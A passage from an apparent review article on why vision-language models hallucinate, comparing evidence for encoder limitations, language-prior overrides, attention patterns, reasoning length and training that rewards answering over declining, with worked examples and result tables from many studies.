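These tests score the match between an image and a caption, so they don't show that the image encoder is at fault. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP was close to chance (50% to 56%) at telling which caption gave the right attributes to the right objects. Yet their probes could read those attributes from CLIP's image vectors with 95% to 99% accuracy. This matters for VLMs such as LLaVA, which use CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder.

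### Image pairs that CLIP cannot tell apart

Tong and colleagues looked for visual information that the image encoder loses. They searched two large collections for pairs of images that CLIP's encoder placed close together (a cosine similarity above 0.95) but DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, placed far apart (below 0.6). They called these CLIP-blind pairs. For each of 150 pairs, they wrote questions about a visible difference, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. These questions make up their benchmark, MMVP, in which a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

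People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, and every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below that. A model that can't tell two images apart will give the same answer twice and fail the pair, so the encoder view predicts scores below chance. But a model that answered from the question alone would fail in the same way. Tong and colleagues swapped and relabelled the answer options to rule out a language error, but a model that expects dogs to face left could still answer "left" every time.

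They also sorted the questions into nine kinds of visual pattern. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP encoders, tended to do worst on the patterns where CLIP also did worst, with a correlation above 0.7. This fits the encoder view, though nine patterns is a small sample and some may be hard for any model. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar search for images likely to make VLMs hallucinate.

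Later encoders of the same family improved on CLIP, but more on some patterns than on others. SigLIP was trained with a different loss function and DFN on filtered data, and both were about twice the size of the original CLIP. On a simplified test of matching two images to two descriptions, CLIP got 19.3% of pairs right, SigLIP 37.8% and DFN 39.3%. Much of the improvement was on viewpoint and on the state or condition of things. Each pattern had 15 pairs, and on whether a specific feature was present, CLIP got only two right, SigLIP three and DFN four.

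Those encoders date from 2024 or earlier. Some developers, including Qwen3-VL's, now continue training the encoder as part of the VLM, so the encoder may learn to keep details that caption matching did not reward.

### Signs of visual-origin hallucination

Xu and colleagues tied hallucination to the image features of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked the model ten POPE-style questions about each image and labelled the image as hallucinated if any answer was wrong. For 500 images of each kind, they then measured the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of its true caption. The similarity averaged 0.158 for images with only correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinated ones. They take this as a sign that the model perceived the hallucinated images less accurately.

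The difference is large, but it could have other causes. A cluttered kitchen offers more chances for error than a portrait of a cat, and a short caption describes it less completely, so clutter could cause both the wrong answers and the low similarity. The labels are also coarse, because one wrong answer in ten marks an image as hallucinated. LLaVA's average accuracy on POPE was 84.2%, so if its errors fell at random, only 0.842¹⁰, or 18%, of images would avoid the label. The label also counts wrong answers of "no" about objects that are in the image, which are errors but not hallucinations.

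Xu and colleagues next examined which parts of the image influenced the answer. They used Smooth Grad-CAM, a method that measures how strongly the output responds to each region of an image and shows the result as a heatmap, averaged over slightly noisy copies. To measure how spread out a heatmap was, they used its normalised entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

where pᵢ is the share of the heat in region i and n is the number of regions. H is 1 when the heat is even and 0 when it is all in one place. When the object was present, entropy was 5.1% higher for wrong answers than for right ones, so attention was more scattered. When the object was absent, entropy was 6.2% lower for wrong answers, which means that attention was concentrated on something irrelevant. In one of their examples, it was on something that looked like the missing object.

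One would expect this if the model sometimes mistakes a knife for a fork. But the differences are small, and the heatmap depends on the decoder as well as the encoder. A decoder whose language prior favours a fork might give more weight to whatever on the table looks most like one.

Xu and colleagues could also reverse answers by changing each pixel by at most 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. This suggests that many answers are close to a decision boundary, though image classifiers in general are vulnerable to such changes.

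### What happens when the encoder changes

To test whether poor visual features cause errors, Xu and colleagues changed the image or the encoder and measured LLaVA-1.5-7B's average accuracy on POPE.

| Change | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.2% |
| Noise added to the image | 73.9% |
| Image shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels | 75.1% |
| Weaker encoder (CLIP ViT-B/16) | 82.2% |
| Stronger encoder (SigLIP-SO400M) | 86.4% |

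They conclude that the quality of visual features drives hallucination about whether objects exist. However, every explanation predicts that a worse image lowers accuracy. If language priors cause hallucination, for example, a blurred photograph gives the decoder less evidence against those priors, so the decoder will follow them more often.

The stronger encoder is a better test because the photographs stay the same. If lost detail caused most of the errors, a much better encoder should remove many of them. The stronger encoder lowered the error rate from 15.8% to 13.6%, removing about one error in seven.

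A defender of the encoder view could reply that SigLIP also learned from matching captions, so it may lose the same details as CLIP. This can be checked against *Diving into Mitigating Hallucinations from a Vision Perspective for Large Vision-Language Models*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a LLaVA-style model with six different encoders and the same 3-billion-parameter language model. POPE asks about equal numbers of present and absent objects, so we can calculate from their precision and recall how often each version missed a present object and how often it said an absent one was there.

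| Encoder | Main strength or training | Accuracy | Present objects missed | Absent objects asserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Matching captions | 87.7% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 87.7% | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| EVA-02 | General features | 87.0% | 14.0% | 12.1% |
| ConvNeXt | General features | 86.6% | 18.1% | 8.7% |
| SAM | Outlining objects | 80.6% | 14.4% | 24.4% |
| Vary | Reading text | 74.2% | 12.6% | 39.1% |
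| All six, weighted by image | | 89.5% | 16.7% | 4.3% |

A badly suited encoder greatly increases hallucination. With Vary as the encoder, the model reported 39% of absent objects as present. But replacing CLIP with DINOv2, which separates the image pairs that CLIP confuses, left accuracy unchanged and slightly increased the number of invented objects. Combining all six encoders reduced the share of absent objects reported as present from 5.7% with CLIP alone to 4.3%, a drop of about a quarter.

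Tong and colleagues found a similar result when they gave LLaVA-1.5 features from both CLIP and DINOv2. Its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, but its POPE score rose only from 85.9 to 86.3. Better encoders therefore seem to prevent some object hallucinations but leave most in place.

The choice of encoder matters more for other kinds of error. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called VHBench-10 from 2,000 images with detailed captions. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the captions to introduce one error at a time, of ten different kinds, which produced about 10,000 pairs of true and false captions. A model fails an item if it gives the false caption a higher probability than the true one. These are the error rates for five of the ten kinds:

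| Encoder | Object category | Colour | Count | Text | Absolute position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.0% | 4.4% | 7.3% | 9.4% | 11.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 14.3% | 8.1% |
| EVA-02 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 7.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.2% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 8.4% | 11.2% |
| SAM | 4.5% | 3.0% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 11.2% |
| Vary | 5.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 8.4% | 14.1% |

The rates are low partly because a decoder may reject an implausible false caption without using the image. The differences between encoders are more informative. CLIP made the fewest errors about which objects were present but the most about how many there were. DINOv2 made a quarter as many colour errors as CLIP but more errors about text. Wang and colleagues highlight Vary's strength at reading text, though it only tied with ConvNeXt there.

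CLIP's results are to be expected given its loss function. Captions usually name the main objects, so CLIP has to encode them, but the exact count seldom helps it pick the right caption. Lost evidence therefore explains wrong counts and colours better than it explains invented objects such as forks.

### The gap between image and text vectors

Evidence can also become unusable between the encoder and the decoder. Image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions of a shared space, a separation known as the modality gap. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) examined a related mismatch in how the two kinds of vector are arranged. For instance, two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, but their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Across a large set of captioned photographs,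 the similarities from an image model and a text model differed about three times as much as those from two text models. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different information in images and captions, so they expect it to persist however large models become.

They then tested what happens when a VLM has never learned to connect an object with its name. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with an encoder that had learned to classify images, and removed a few concepts, including pizza and umbrellas, from the paired image-text data. The encoder could already recognise these objects, and the language model knew the words for them. The VLM named them in only 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% for a version trained on all the data. In one object hallucination, it described a woman with an umbrella as holding a colourful kite. The VLM lacked practice in translating the encoder's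 output for umbrellas into words.

Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models that differed only in their vision encoder. Models whose image vectors were arranged more like the language model's text vectors did better on four tests of common VLM failures, including MMVP. On two tests of visual reasoning, this similarity was almost unrelated to performance. They acknowledge they have not shown that fixing the mismatch would fix the failures.

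Their claim that no projector could overcome the mismatch also seems too strong. They point out that the caption "green" doesn't convey the exact shade in a picture. But a VLM goes from the picture to the word, so it can answer "green" without having to recover the shade from the word.

Saini and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that training pushes visual tokens too close to text, so general patterns of language mask the visual detail. They identified the few directions along which caption vectors vary most and removed each visual token's component along those directions. POPE scores rose from 82.8 to 83.8 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 87.3 to 88.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 53% to 46% for LLaVA and from 35% to 30% for Qwen, though LLaVA's captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects that were in the image.

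Both groups could be right, because they measured different things. Gideoni and colleagues compared how image vectors and text vectors are arranged in separate models, while Saini and colleagues measured how far visual tokens lie along text directions inside the decoder.

Subtracting part of a vector cannot add visual evidence, so unless the corrections happened by chance, the encoder had already kept what the model needed to avoid those errors, and the decoder had failed to use it. A model with no separate vision encoder can also give the answer its language prior supports when the image contradicts it, so this kind of mistake does not require a lossy encoder.

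## The view that language expectations override the image

When the encoder has kept the evidence but the answer is still wrong, many researchers think the language prior outweighed that evidence. A prior override is an error in which the image supports one answer but the model gives a different one that its language prior supports.

### How a decoder comes to expect a fork

A VLM's decoder usually begins as a language model trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Forks and plates often appear together in that text, so the model learns to make "fork" more likely after "plate". Captions strengthen the association, because photographs of laid tables usually contain forks.

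The expectation is useful, and a person looking at a blurred photograph would rely on it too. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine it with the image:

p(fork | image, text) / p(no fork | image, text) = [p(fork | text) / p(no fork | text)] × [p(image | fork, text) / p(image | no fork, text)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior and the second is the visual evidence. Suppose the text makes a fork nine times as likely as no fork, but the photograph is 30 times as likely if there is no fork. The odds of a fork are 9/30, a probability of 23%, so the model should leave the fork out. If the model instead gives the visual evidence half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale, the factor of 30 shrinks to √30, or about 5.5. The probability rises to 62%, and the model writes "fork". VLMs don't calculate with this formula, but it shows that an override can happen because the prior is too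 strong or because the model gives the image too little weight.

The decoder has to make this trade-off at every token. It can predict words such as "of" and "with" almost without the image, but the logit for "fork" depends both on what usually comes next and on what the visual tokens contain.

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrated the trade-off with a picture of a black banana. Adding noise to the picture lowered the probability of "black", and models came to favour the usual colours, yellow and green. Noise also made models more likely to invent objects that often appear with dining tables.

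### Subtracting the expectation

Leng and colleagues turned this observation into a correction called visual contrastive decoding (VCD). The model processes the question twice, once with the real image and once with a noisy copy. The noisy run is meant to show what the model expects when the image carries little information, and VCD subtracts it:

logit_VCD(y) = (1 + α) · logit(y | image) − α · logit(y | noisy image)

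The weight α sets the strength of the correction, and their default was 1. The following example applies the correction to invented logits for the question "Is there a fork in the image?"

| | "Yes" | "No" | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real image | 2.0 | 1.8 | 55% |
| Noisy image | 2.4 | 1.0 | 80% |
| VCD, α = 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 27% |

The real image cuts the lead of "yes" from 1.4 to 0.2, so it must contain some evidence against the fork. VCD subtracts another 1.2, which changes the answer to "no". Leng and colleagues reported F1 gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, and many later methods use the same idea.

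VCD helps only if noise pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, express this as a condition. Let Δ be an answer's logit with the real image minus its logit with the noisy one. VCD then changes the right answer's lead over the wrong one by:

α · (Δ_right − Δ_wrong)

In the example, this is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the difference is negative, VCD makes the error more likely.

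In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found that noise tended to make LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "yes" less often, the opposite of its effect in the example. On POPE questions with randomly chosen absent objects, the model answered "yes" 39% of the time with real images and 28% with noisy ones. Subtracting the noisy run therefore raised the "yes" rate to 46%. This was closer to the correct rate of 50%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On an adversarial set where the model already answered "yes" 54% of the time, VCD raised the rate to 63% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave gains similar to those of contrastive methods.

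Much of the remaining gain came from a secondary rule in VCD, which discards any token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability. On a question about a mobile phone, LLaVA assigned a probability of 91.2% to "no" and 8.8% to "yes", so the rule removed "yes". Without the rule, a model that samples its answers in proportion to their probabilities would wrongly answer "yes" 8.8% of the time. Leng and colleagues' baseline sampled this way without the rule, which made VCD look better than it was.

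In Chen and colleagues' tests, VCD raised the share of present objects that the model confirmed from 74.4% to 76.6%, but it also raised the share of absent objects that the model asserted from 8.1% to 10.4%. Accuracy stayed at 83.1%. AvisC, a variant that manipulates the visual tokens instead of adding noise to the picture, improved on both original figures, with 76.0% and 7.0%, so contrasting two runs can work. VCD's weak results are mostly evidence that a noisy picture is a poor way to measure a language prior. They don't show how often the prior causes hallucinations.

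### When the image contradicts the expectation

Images that contradict language expectations test this view more directly. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) assembled 2,320 such conflicts and drew their main results from WHOOPS, a set of synthetic images that defy common sense. One shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. For each model, they kept only the conflicts where it gave the expected answer without the image, which left about 400 WHOOPS items for each of eleven open models. The models came from eight architectures, including one with no vision encoder, and the largest had 12 billion parameters.

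With clean images, the answer that the image supported won 64% to 82% of the time, depending on the model. The prior overrode the image in the rest. To see what tips the decision, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this formula to each model's decisions:

log-odds(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c

Here τ is the clarity of the image, which is 1 for a clean image and falls towards 0 as the image degrades. π is the strength of the prior, meaning how much the model prefers the expected answer when it has no image, relative to the average conflict. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a was 0.31 and b was 0.22. Suppose the model follows a clean image over an average prior 73% of the time (log-odds of about 1.0). Blurring that cuts τ to 0.1 lowers the log-odds by 0.31 × 2.3 = 0.71, so the model follows the image 57% of the time. A prior that is one logit stronger lowers the log-odds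 by another 0.22, which reduces the figure to 52%.

Both effects were reliably above zero on ten of the eleven models, but the effect of the prior was uncertain for Gemma-3-12B. In most fits the two effects were additive, so blur reduced the image's influence by about the same amount in log-odds whether the prior was weak or strong. On three LLaVA models, the researchers also strengthened or weakened the prior by adding text before the statement, and the models' decisions shifted as predicted. This is good evidence that the prior affects the answer, rather than just being stronger on conflicts that are hard for some other reason.

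But the effects are small. Together, clarity and prior strength explained only 3% to 10% of the deviance on held-out conflicts, where deviance measures the error in the predicted probabilities. Given one conflict where the model followed the image and one where it followed the prior, the formula ranked them correctly 60% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If strong expectations were the main cause of overrides, prior strength should predict them much better than this. The selection of items may partly explain the weak result. Every prior was strong enough to determine the model's answer without the image, and this narrower range leaves less for prior strength to explain.

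The visual evidence against the prior came mostly from the contradicting object, the eagle. On ten of the eleven models, degrading the eagle shifted the decision towards the prior more than degrading the rest of the picture did. When the whole image was blurry, restoring the object alone raised the image's win rate by 10 to 35 percentage points. Sharpening the object in an already clear image did not help, contrary to Vankadaru and DuTell's prediction.

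They then used activation patching to trace the evidence through the network, running each model on the clean image while overwriting some of its activations with those from a greyscale copy. In early layers, overwriting the image positions reproduced the whole effect of removing the colour. In later layers, the effect came mainly from overwriting the position where the model produces its answer. This shift happened 53% to 74% of the way through the layers in all eleven models.

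A small set of attention heads carries this evidence into the answer. On seven of the eight architectures, removing the 20 most important heads reversed 4% to 25% of the decisions that had matched the image. Removing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. On nine models, tripling the signal from the top 20 heads reversed 12% to 33% of the decisions that had matched the language prior. In those reversed cases, some evidence for the image's answer was probably present but too weak to override the prior.

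Amplifying these heads left at least two thirds of the overrides in place. It also transferred poorly to ViLP, another set of conflicts, where it beat amplifying random heads on only five of the nine models and turned too many correct answers into errors. The evidence followed the same path through the model when the image agreed with the prior, so overrides seem to arise in the ordinary process of reading an image rather than in a special circuit for conflicts.

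Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the behavioural tests on three frontier models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Degrading the image made all three less likely to give the answer the image supported. They kept that answer 83% to 91% of the time when given a crop of the contradicting object, and 30% to 51% of the time when given a random crop of equal size. The lower rate for random crops is not alarming, because a random crop may leave out the eagle, and "parrot" is then a reasonable guess. The role of prior strength is less certain for these models, since the researchers used priors measured on the open models. The experiments on attention heads covered only open models.

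The findings also carry over only partly to ordinary photographs. On yes/no questions about them, three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 points less accurate when the image contradicted the answer they gave from the text alone. But that answer mostly reflected a default "yes" or "no" rather than knowledge about the object. Of 19 tests the researchers specified in advance, only two succeeded on every model, and seven failed outright.

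### Expectations that come from the prompt

The expectation can also come from the user's prompt. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision–Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts that overstated the number of objects in an image, such as "Describe the four waterlilies in the image" for a picture of three. They used only pictures whose objects the model had counted correctly when asked directly, so an inability to count could not explain the errors.

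With two to four objects, the three 7-billion-parameter models usually gave the true number, though they followed the false number in the prompt in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. Above four objects, they followed it up to 80% to 90% of the time. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models also assigned less confidence to the true count when there were more objects, which fits the idea that text overrides the image when the visual evidence is weak. For individual pictures, though, the correlation between confidence and behaviour was only 0.10 to 0.46.

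Rudman and colleagues then disabled three to ten attention heads in each model by replacing their output with its average:

| Model | False count, before | False count, after | True count, before | True count, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Disabling random heads in the same layers lowered the rate of false counts by only 2 to 6 points. The targeted heads also mattered when the prompt gave an object the wrong colour. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL, which have different vision encoders but the same language model, shared their two most important heads and half of their top ten. This suggests the behaviour comes from the language model.

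These results are much cleaner than those on WHOOPS, perhaps because copying a number from the prompt is simpler than expecting an image to show a parrot. Disabling the heads changed POPE accuracy by at most one point, so they have little to do with the errors that POPE measures. When a model reports a fork that nobody has mentioned, the error must have another source.

### Looking for the source of learned expectations

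*FADE* (Guo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language priors come from the decoder's feed-forward layers, which alternate with its attention layers and process each token separately. Earlier research on language models found that feed-forward layers also store factual associations.

One study measured how much each component of LLaVA-1.5-7B raised the logit of the correct answer relative to the wrong one on adversarial POPE questions. Attention favoured the correct answer both when the model was right (+1.2) and when it was wrong (+0.8). Feed-forward layers 16 to 22 contributed +8.4 when the model was right and −3.5 when it was wrong. In the failures, the correct answer had the higher logit in the middle layers but fell below the wrong answer in later ones.

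This analysis used 50 questions, and the model got only ten wrong. Some component must push the model toward each wrong answer, so finding that component does not show that the push came from language. Feed-forward layers also process what the attention layers bring from the image, so the error could come from a blurred knife that looks like a fork. These layers also contributed most to the correct answers, so they cannot be only a source of harmful priors.

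Guo and colleagues then weakened the suspect layers by multiplying their output by (1 − α), with α set to 0.6 for layer 18 of LLaVA. On adversarial questions from three image collections, LLaVA's accuracy rose by 0.1 points on one and fell by 0.9 and 0.4 on the others. The share of its captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.8% to 46.6%, but the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the image. InstructBLIP's share fell more, from 63.4% to 49.2%. In the same comparison, VCD increased LLaVA's share to 58.6%. If layer 18 were the main source of invented objects in LLaVA, cutting its output by more than half should have reduced them more.

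In the dual-pathway study, Liu and colleagues searched more widely, using activation patching on 1,000 adversarial POPE questions for each of five models. They found 26 to 48 components per model whose effects differed clearly between right and wrong answers. Components with larger effects when the model answered correctly formed a grounding pathway, mostly in the middle and later layers. Those with larger effects during hallucinations formed a hallucination pathway, concentrated in the early layers and at the two ends of the network. Scaling down the hallucination pathway removed up to 76% of object hallucinations and lowered accuracy by no more than 2 points.

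The researchers measured this reduction on questions they had not used to find the components, so the components probably help cause the errors. But the name "hallucination pathway" describes only their effect, and they could be carrying expectations from language, faulty visual features or a general tendency to answer "yes".

Liu and colleagues also report that the grounding pathway reversed its role during hallucinations, with its components supporting the wrong answer. This is not very surprising, because patching restores parts of the normal run, and in these cases the normal run ended in the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answer trails the wrong one by 2 logits in the normal run and is level with it when noise replaces the visual tokens. Restoring a component that carries image information will then tend to move the difference from 0 towards −2. Still, the finding shows that image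 information can contribute to a hallucination, which we would not expect if hallucination were purely a contest between a truthful image and a misleading prior.

### Why longer answers contain more inventions

Asking for more detail makes models hallucinate more, as Li and colleagues saw when they reworded a prompt. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate because each wrong word becomes context for the next word, and that the growing text gives the decoder more to rely on besides the image.

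Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, measured how much the image contributes to each token by comparing the token's log-probability with and without visual input. For LLaVA-1.5, the average difference fell from 0.39 in the first half of an answer to 0.07 in the second, which means the image made a typical token about 48% more likely early on but only 7% more likely later. For another model, Shikra, the difference fell from 1.13 to 0.41. However, the measure was a poor guide to individual errors, since it would pick out a hallucinated token from a pair containing one hallucinated and one other token only 59% of the time.

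Zheng, Qian and colleagues argue in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* that length matters because the model runs out of things it can recognise. A detailed description has to keep adding new objects. After mentioning a plate, broccoli and a table, the model may add objects that usually appear with them, whether or not they are in the image.

To test this, they gave three open models 500 photographs and recorded how far through each answer the invented objects appeared. When they cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, leaving less to describe, the invented objects appeared earlier. The same happened when the prompt already contained two sentences describing the image and asked for other details. The second result also fits the usual explanation, because those sentences give the decoder more text to condition on. The cropping result is better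 evidence because cropping adds no text.

When Zheng and colleagues asked for a description of each image in five different ways, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one answer. Random errors that accumulated as the text grew would vary more. The scene seems to prompt particular objects, as one would expect if the model is completing a familiar pattern.

### Does longer reasoning weaken the link to the image?

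Many recent VLMs write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives the decoder far more text to condition on. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from, at 3 and 7 billion parameters. All eight did worse on five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. They attended less to visual tokens, and this attention fell further as the reasoning grew longer. *v1* (2025) also reports that attention to the image fell steadily as another 7-billion-parameter reasoning model generated text.

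The length of the reasoning cannot be the whole cause. When Liu and colleagues steered the same models from shorter to longer reasoning, performance first rose and then fell, and an empty chain of reasoning did worse than a normal one. Models trained only with reinforcement learning also did better than those that had first learned from worked examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026) found that invented content came mainly from steps where the model makes free associations, which they call divergent thinking. The content of the reasoning may therefore matter more than its length.

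More reasoning also does not reliably fix poor grounding in stronger models. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (2026) reports that grounding problems persisted in tests of spatial perception when Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning budget was raised from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens and GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high.

A model may still use information from an image after its attention to the image declines. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, blocked Qwen2.5-VL-32B's access to the visual tokens at different points in its answer, while keeping everything it had already computed. When the model directly answered a question such as how many green objects were in a scene, blocking access after it had processed the question made no observable difference. When it reasoned first, early blocking reduced its accuracy, but the loss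 was small if blocking began after it had written 64 tokens.

The loss depended on whether the text contained the information the model needed. It disappeared when the text gave the colours of all the objects, but not when text of the same length was about something else. Once the model has written down the colours, it can count them from its own words, so its attention to the image can fall without harm. However, if it writes down a colour wrongly, the error may go uncorrected.

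### The dispute over attention

Many papers go further and blame hallucinations on too little attention to the image. An attention weight is the share that a head gives to one token when it gathers information for another, so the total weight on visual tokens seems like a simple measure of how much the model uses the image. Several methods try to reduce hallucinations by increasing this total. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) is a recent example of the argument behind them, reporting that hallucinated tokens had weaker and more scattered visual attention than grounded ones in the reasoning models it covers.

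Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, show how such a comparison can mislead. They examined LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 5,000 photographs. On average, real objects received more visual attention than invented ones. But attention falls as a caption goes on, and invented objects tend to come late. At the same position in a caption, invented objects usually received as much attention as real ones or more.

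This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Invented numbers show how it happens:

| | Attention, early in caption | Attention, late in caption | Share mentioned early | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Invented objects | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Invented objects receive slightly more attention in both parts of the caption, but their overall average is much lower because most of them appear late.

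Repetition also distorts the comparison. The first mention of an object draws more visual attention than later mentions, and captions repeat real objects more often than invented ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and invented objects largely disappeared. The attention gap in other models could have the same cause if their invented objects also come late in the caption.

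Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found no systematic difference in how much attention real and invented objects received. They studied the same model as Zohrabi and colleagues, using 500 photographs, but averaged attention over later layers (20 to 27 rather than 5 to 18). In those layers, attention converged on specific regions of the image for both real and invented objects.

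Wang and colleagues found that the difference lay in what those regions contained. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's intermediate activations into the words they would produce if the model stopped there. For a real suitcase, the regions with the most attention yielded pieces of the word "suitcase". For a mobile phone that the model hallucinated, it attended to a blurry patch on the ground that did not yield "phone". Increasing the attention in such a case would give more weight to the same patch.

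More attention to the image also fails to help if the model cannot reject the answer that the text makes likely. In *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball on a beach, with the text "Some women are playing __ on the beach." A model may fill in "volleyball". All five open models they tested completed fewer sentences correctly when their text-only preference for the wrong word was stronger.

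They also asked four of the models simple questions about the images. When a model had kept the wrong word suggested by its prior, it still correctly said "yes" when asked about the real activity in 64% to 93% of cases, but it correctly said "no" to false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30%. A tendency to say "yes" probably accounts for some of this difference, but it is less likely to explain why the same models rejected 53% to 61% of the false statements when they had used the image to correct their first guess.

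Wang and colleagues roughly estimated how many hallucinations come from expectations. They masked the regions LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to most when it named an invented object, then had it describe the image again. If the object disappeared from the description, they attributed the hallucination to an ambiguous region, such as a round ceramic shape that the model took for a bowl. If the object remained and attention moved elsewhere, as with a microwave in a kitchen that had none, they attributed the hallucination to a contextual prior. Ambiguous regions accounted for about twice as many hallucinations as contextual priors.

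This result suggests that language expectations alone cause a minority of the invented objects in that model's captions. But expectations may also have contributed to many of the errors attributed to vision in the masking test, because a model is more likely to identify a vague round shape as a bowl when the shape is on a kitchen table.

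## The view that training and scoring reward answering over declining

A fourth explanation is that developers train and score models in ways that reward answering over declining. If training never includes questions the model should decline, and scoring gives no credit for declining, one would expect the model to always answer.

### What ignoring the image costs in training

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) starts from the loss that VLMs minimise in training. For each example, the loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident in the right answer and large when it is confident in a wrong one.

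Suppose the training data often ask "Is there a fork in the image?", the right answer is "yes" 90% of the time, and the photograph always settles the matter. A model that reads the photograph can be certain and pay nothing. A model that ignores it does best by giving "yes" a probability of 90% every time. It pays 0.15 bits when the answer is "yes" and 3.32 bits when it is "no", which averages out at:

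0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32 = 0.47 bits

If "yes" is right 99% of the time, the average cost falls to 0.08 bits.

The general result has the same form. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the image. The lowest loss any model can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and the image are known. A model that ignores the image can do no better than H(A | Q). The difference is the information that the image adds to the question:

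H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

When the question alone nearly determines the answer, this difference is small, so a model that uses the image has only a slightly lower training loss than one that ignores it. In the 99% case, the model that ignores the image still incurs a loss of 6.6 bits every time the answer is "no". Nearly all the training pressure to use the image comes from these exceptions, so it matters how many of them the training data contain.

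If this argument explains mirages, models should answer without an image most often where the image improves accuracy least. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on about 4,750 questions from ten domains. On scanned documents, where the image raised average accuracy from 12% to 89%, the models gave a real answer to 39% of questions without it. On microscopy, where the image raised accuracy only from 57% to 60%, they answered 86%. Across the ten domain averages, the rate of answering without the image correlated at −0.87 with the accuracy gained from seeing it.

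Most of that pattern came from differences between question formats. The correlation was −0.07 among multiple-choice questions and −0.05 among open-ended ones, though it was −0.48 among a small group of yes/no questions. A list of options may prompt a model to pick one. The test is also indirect, because the theory is about training data and the test used benchmark questions.

### Training models to decline

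The second part of the argument doesn't depend on how much the image adds. Ordinary training pairs each question with the image it is about, so the loss places no constraint on what a model does when the image is blank, missing or of something else. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

p(answer | question, no image) = Σᵥ p(answer | question, v) · p(v | question)

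They assume this formula without deriving it. It would explain the alarming diagnoses that Asadi and colleagues got from Gemini 3 Pro, since scans often enter datasets because they show something wrong. The premise that training never covers missing images does not hold for some recent models, since OpenAI trained GPT-5 to report missing inputs. But deceptive answers then became less common, which supports the argument.

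To test it, Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned ten open VLMs with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 3,000 questions. Each question appeared four times: with its own image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same domain (such as another patient's chest X-ray) and with a wrong image from a different domain. The target response for the last three was a sentence declining to answer. They then tested the models on 1,000 new questions in the same four versions, and counted a mirage whenever a model treated a black or wrong image as the one the question was about.

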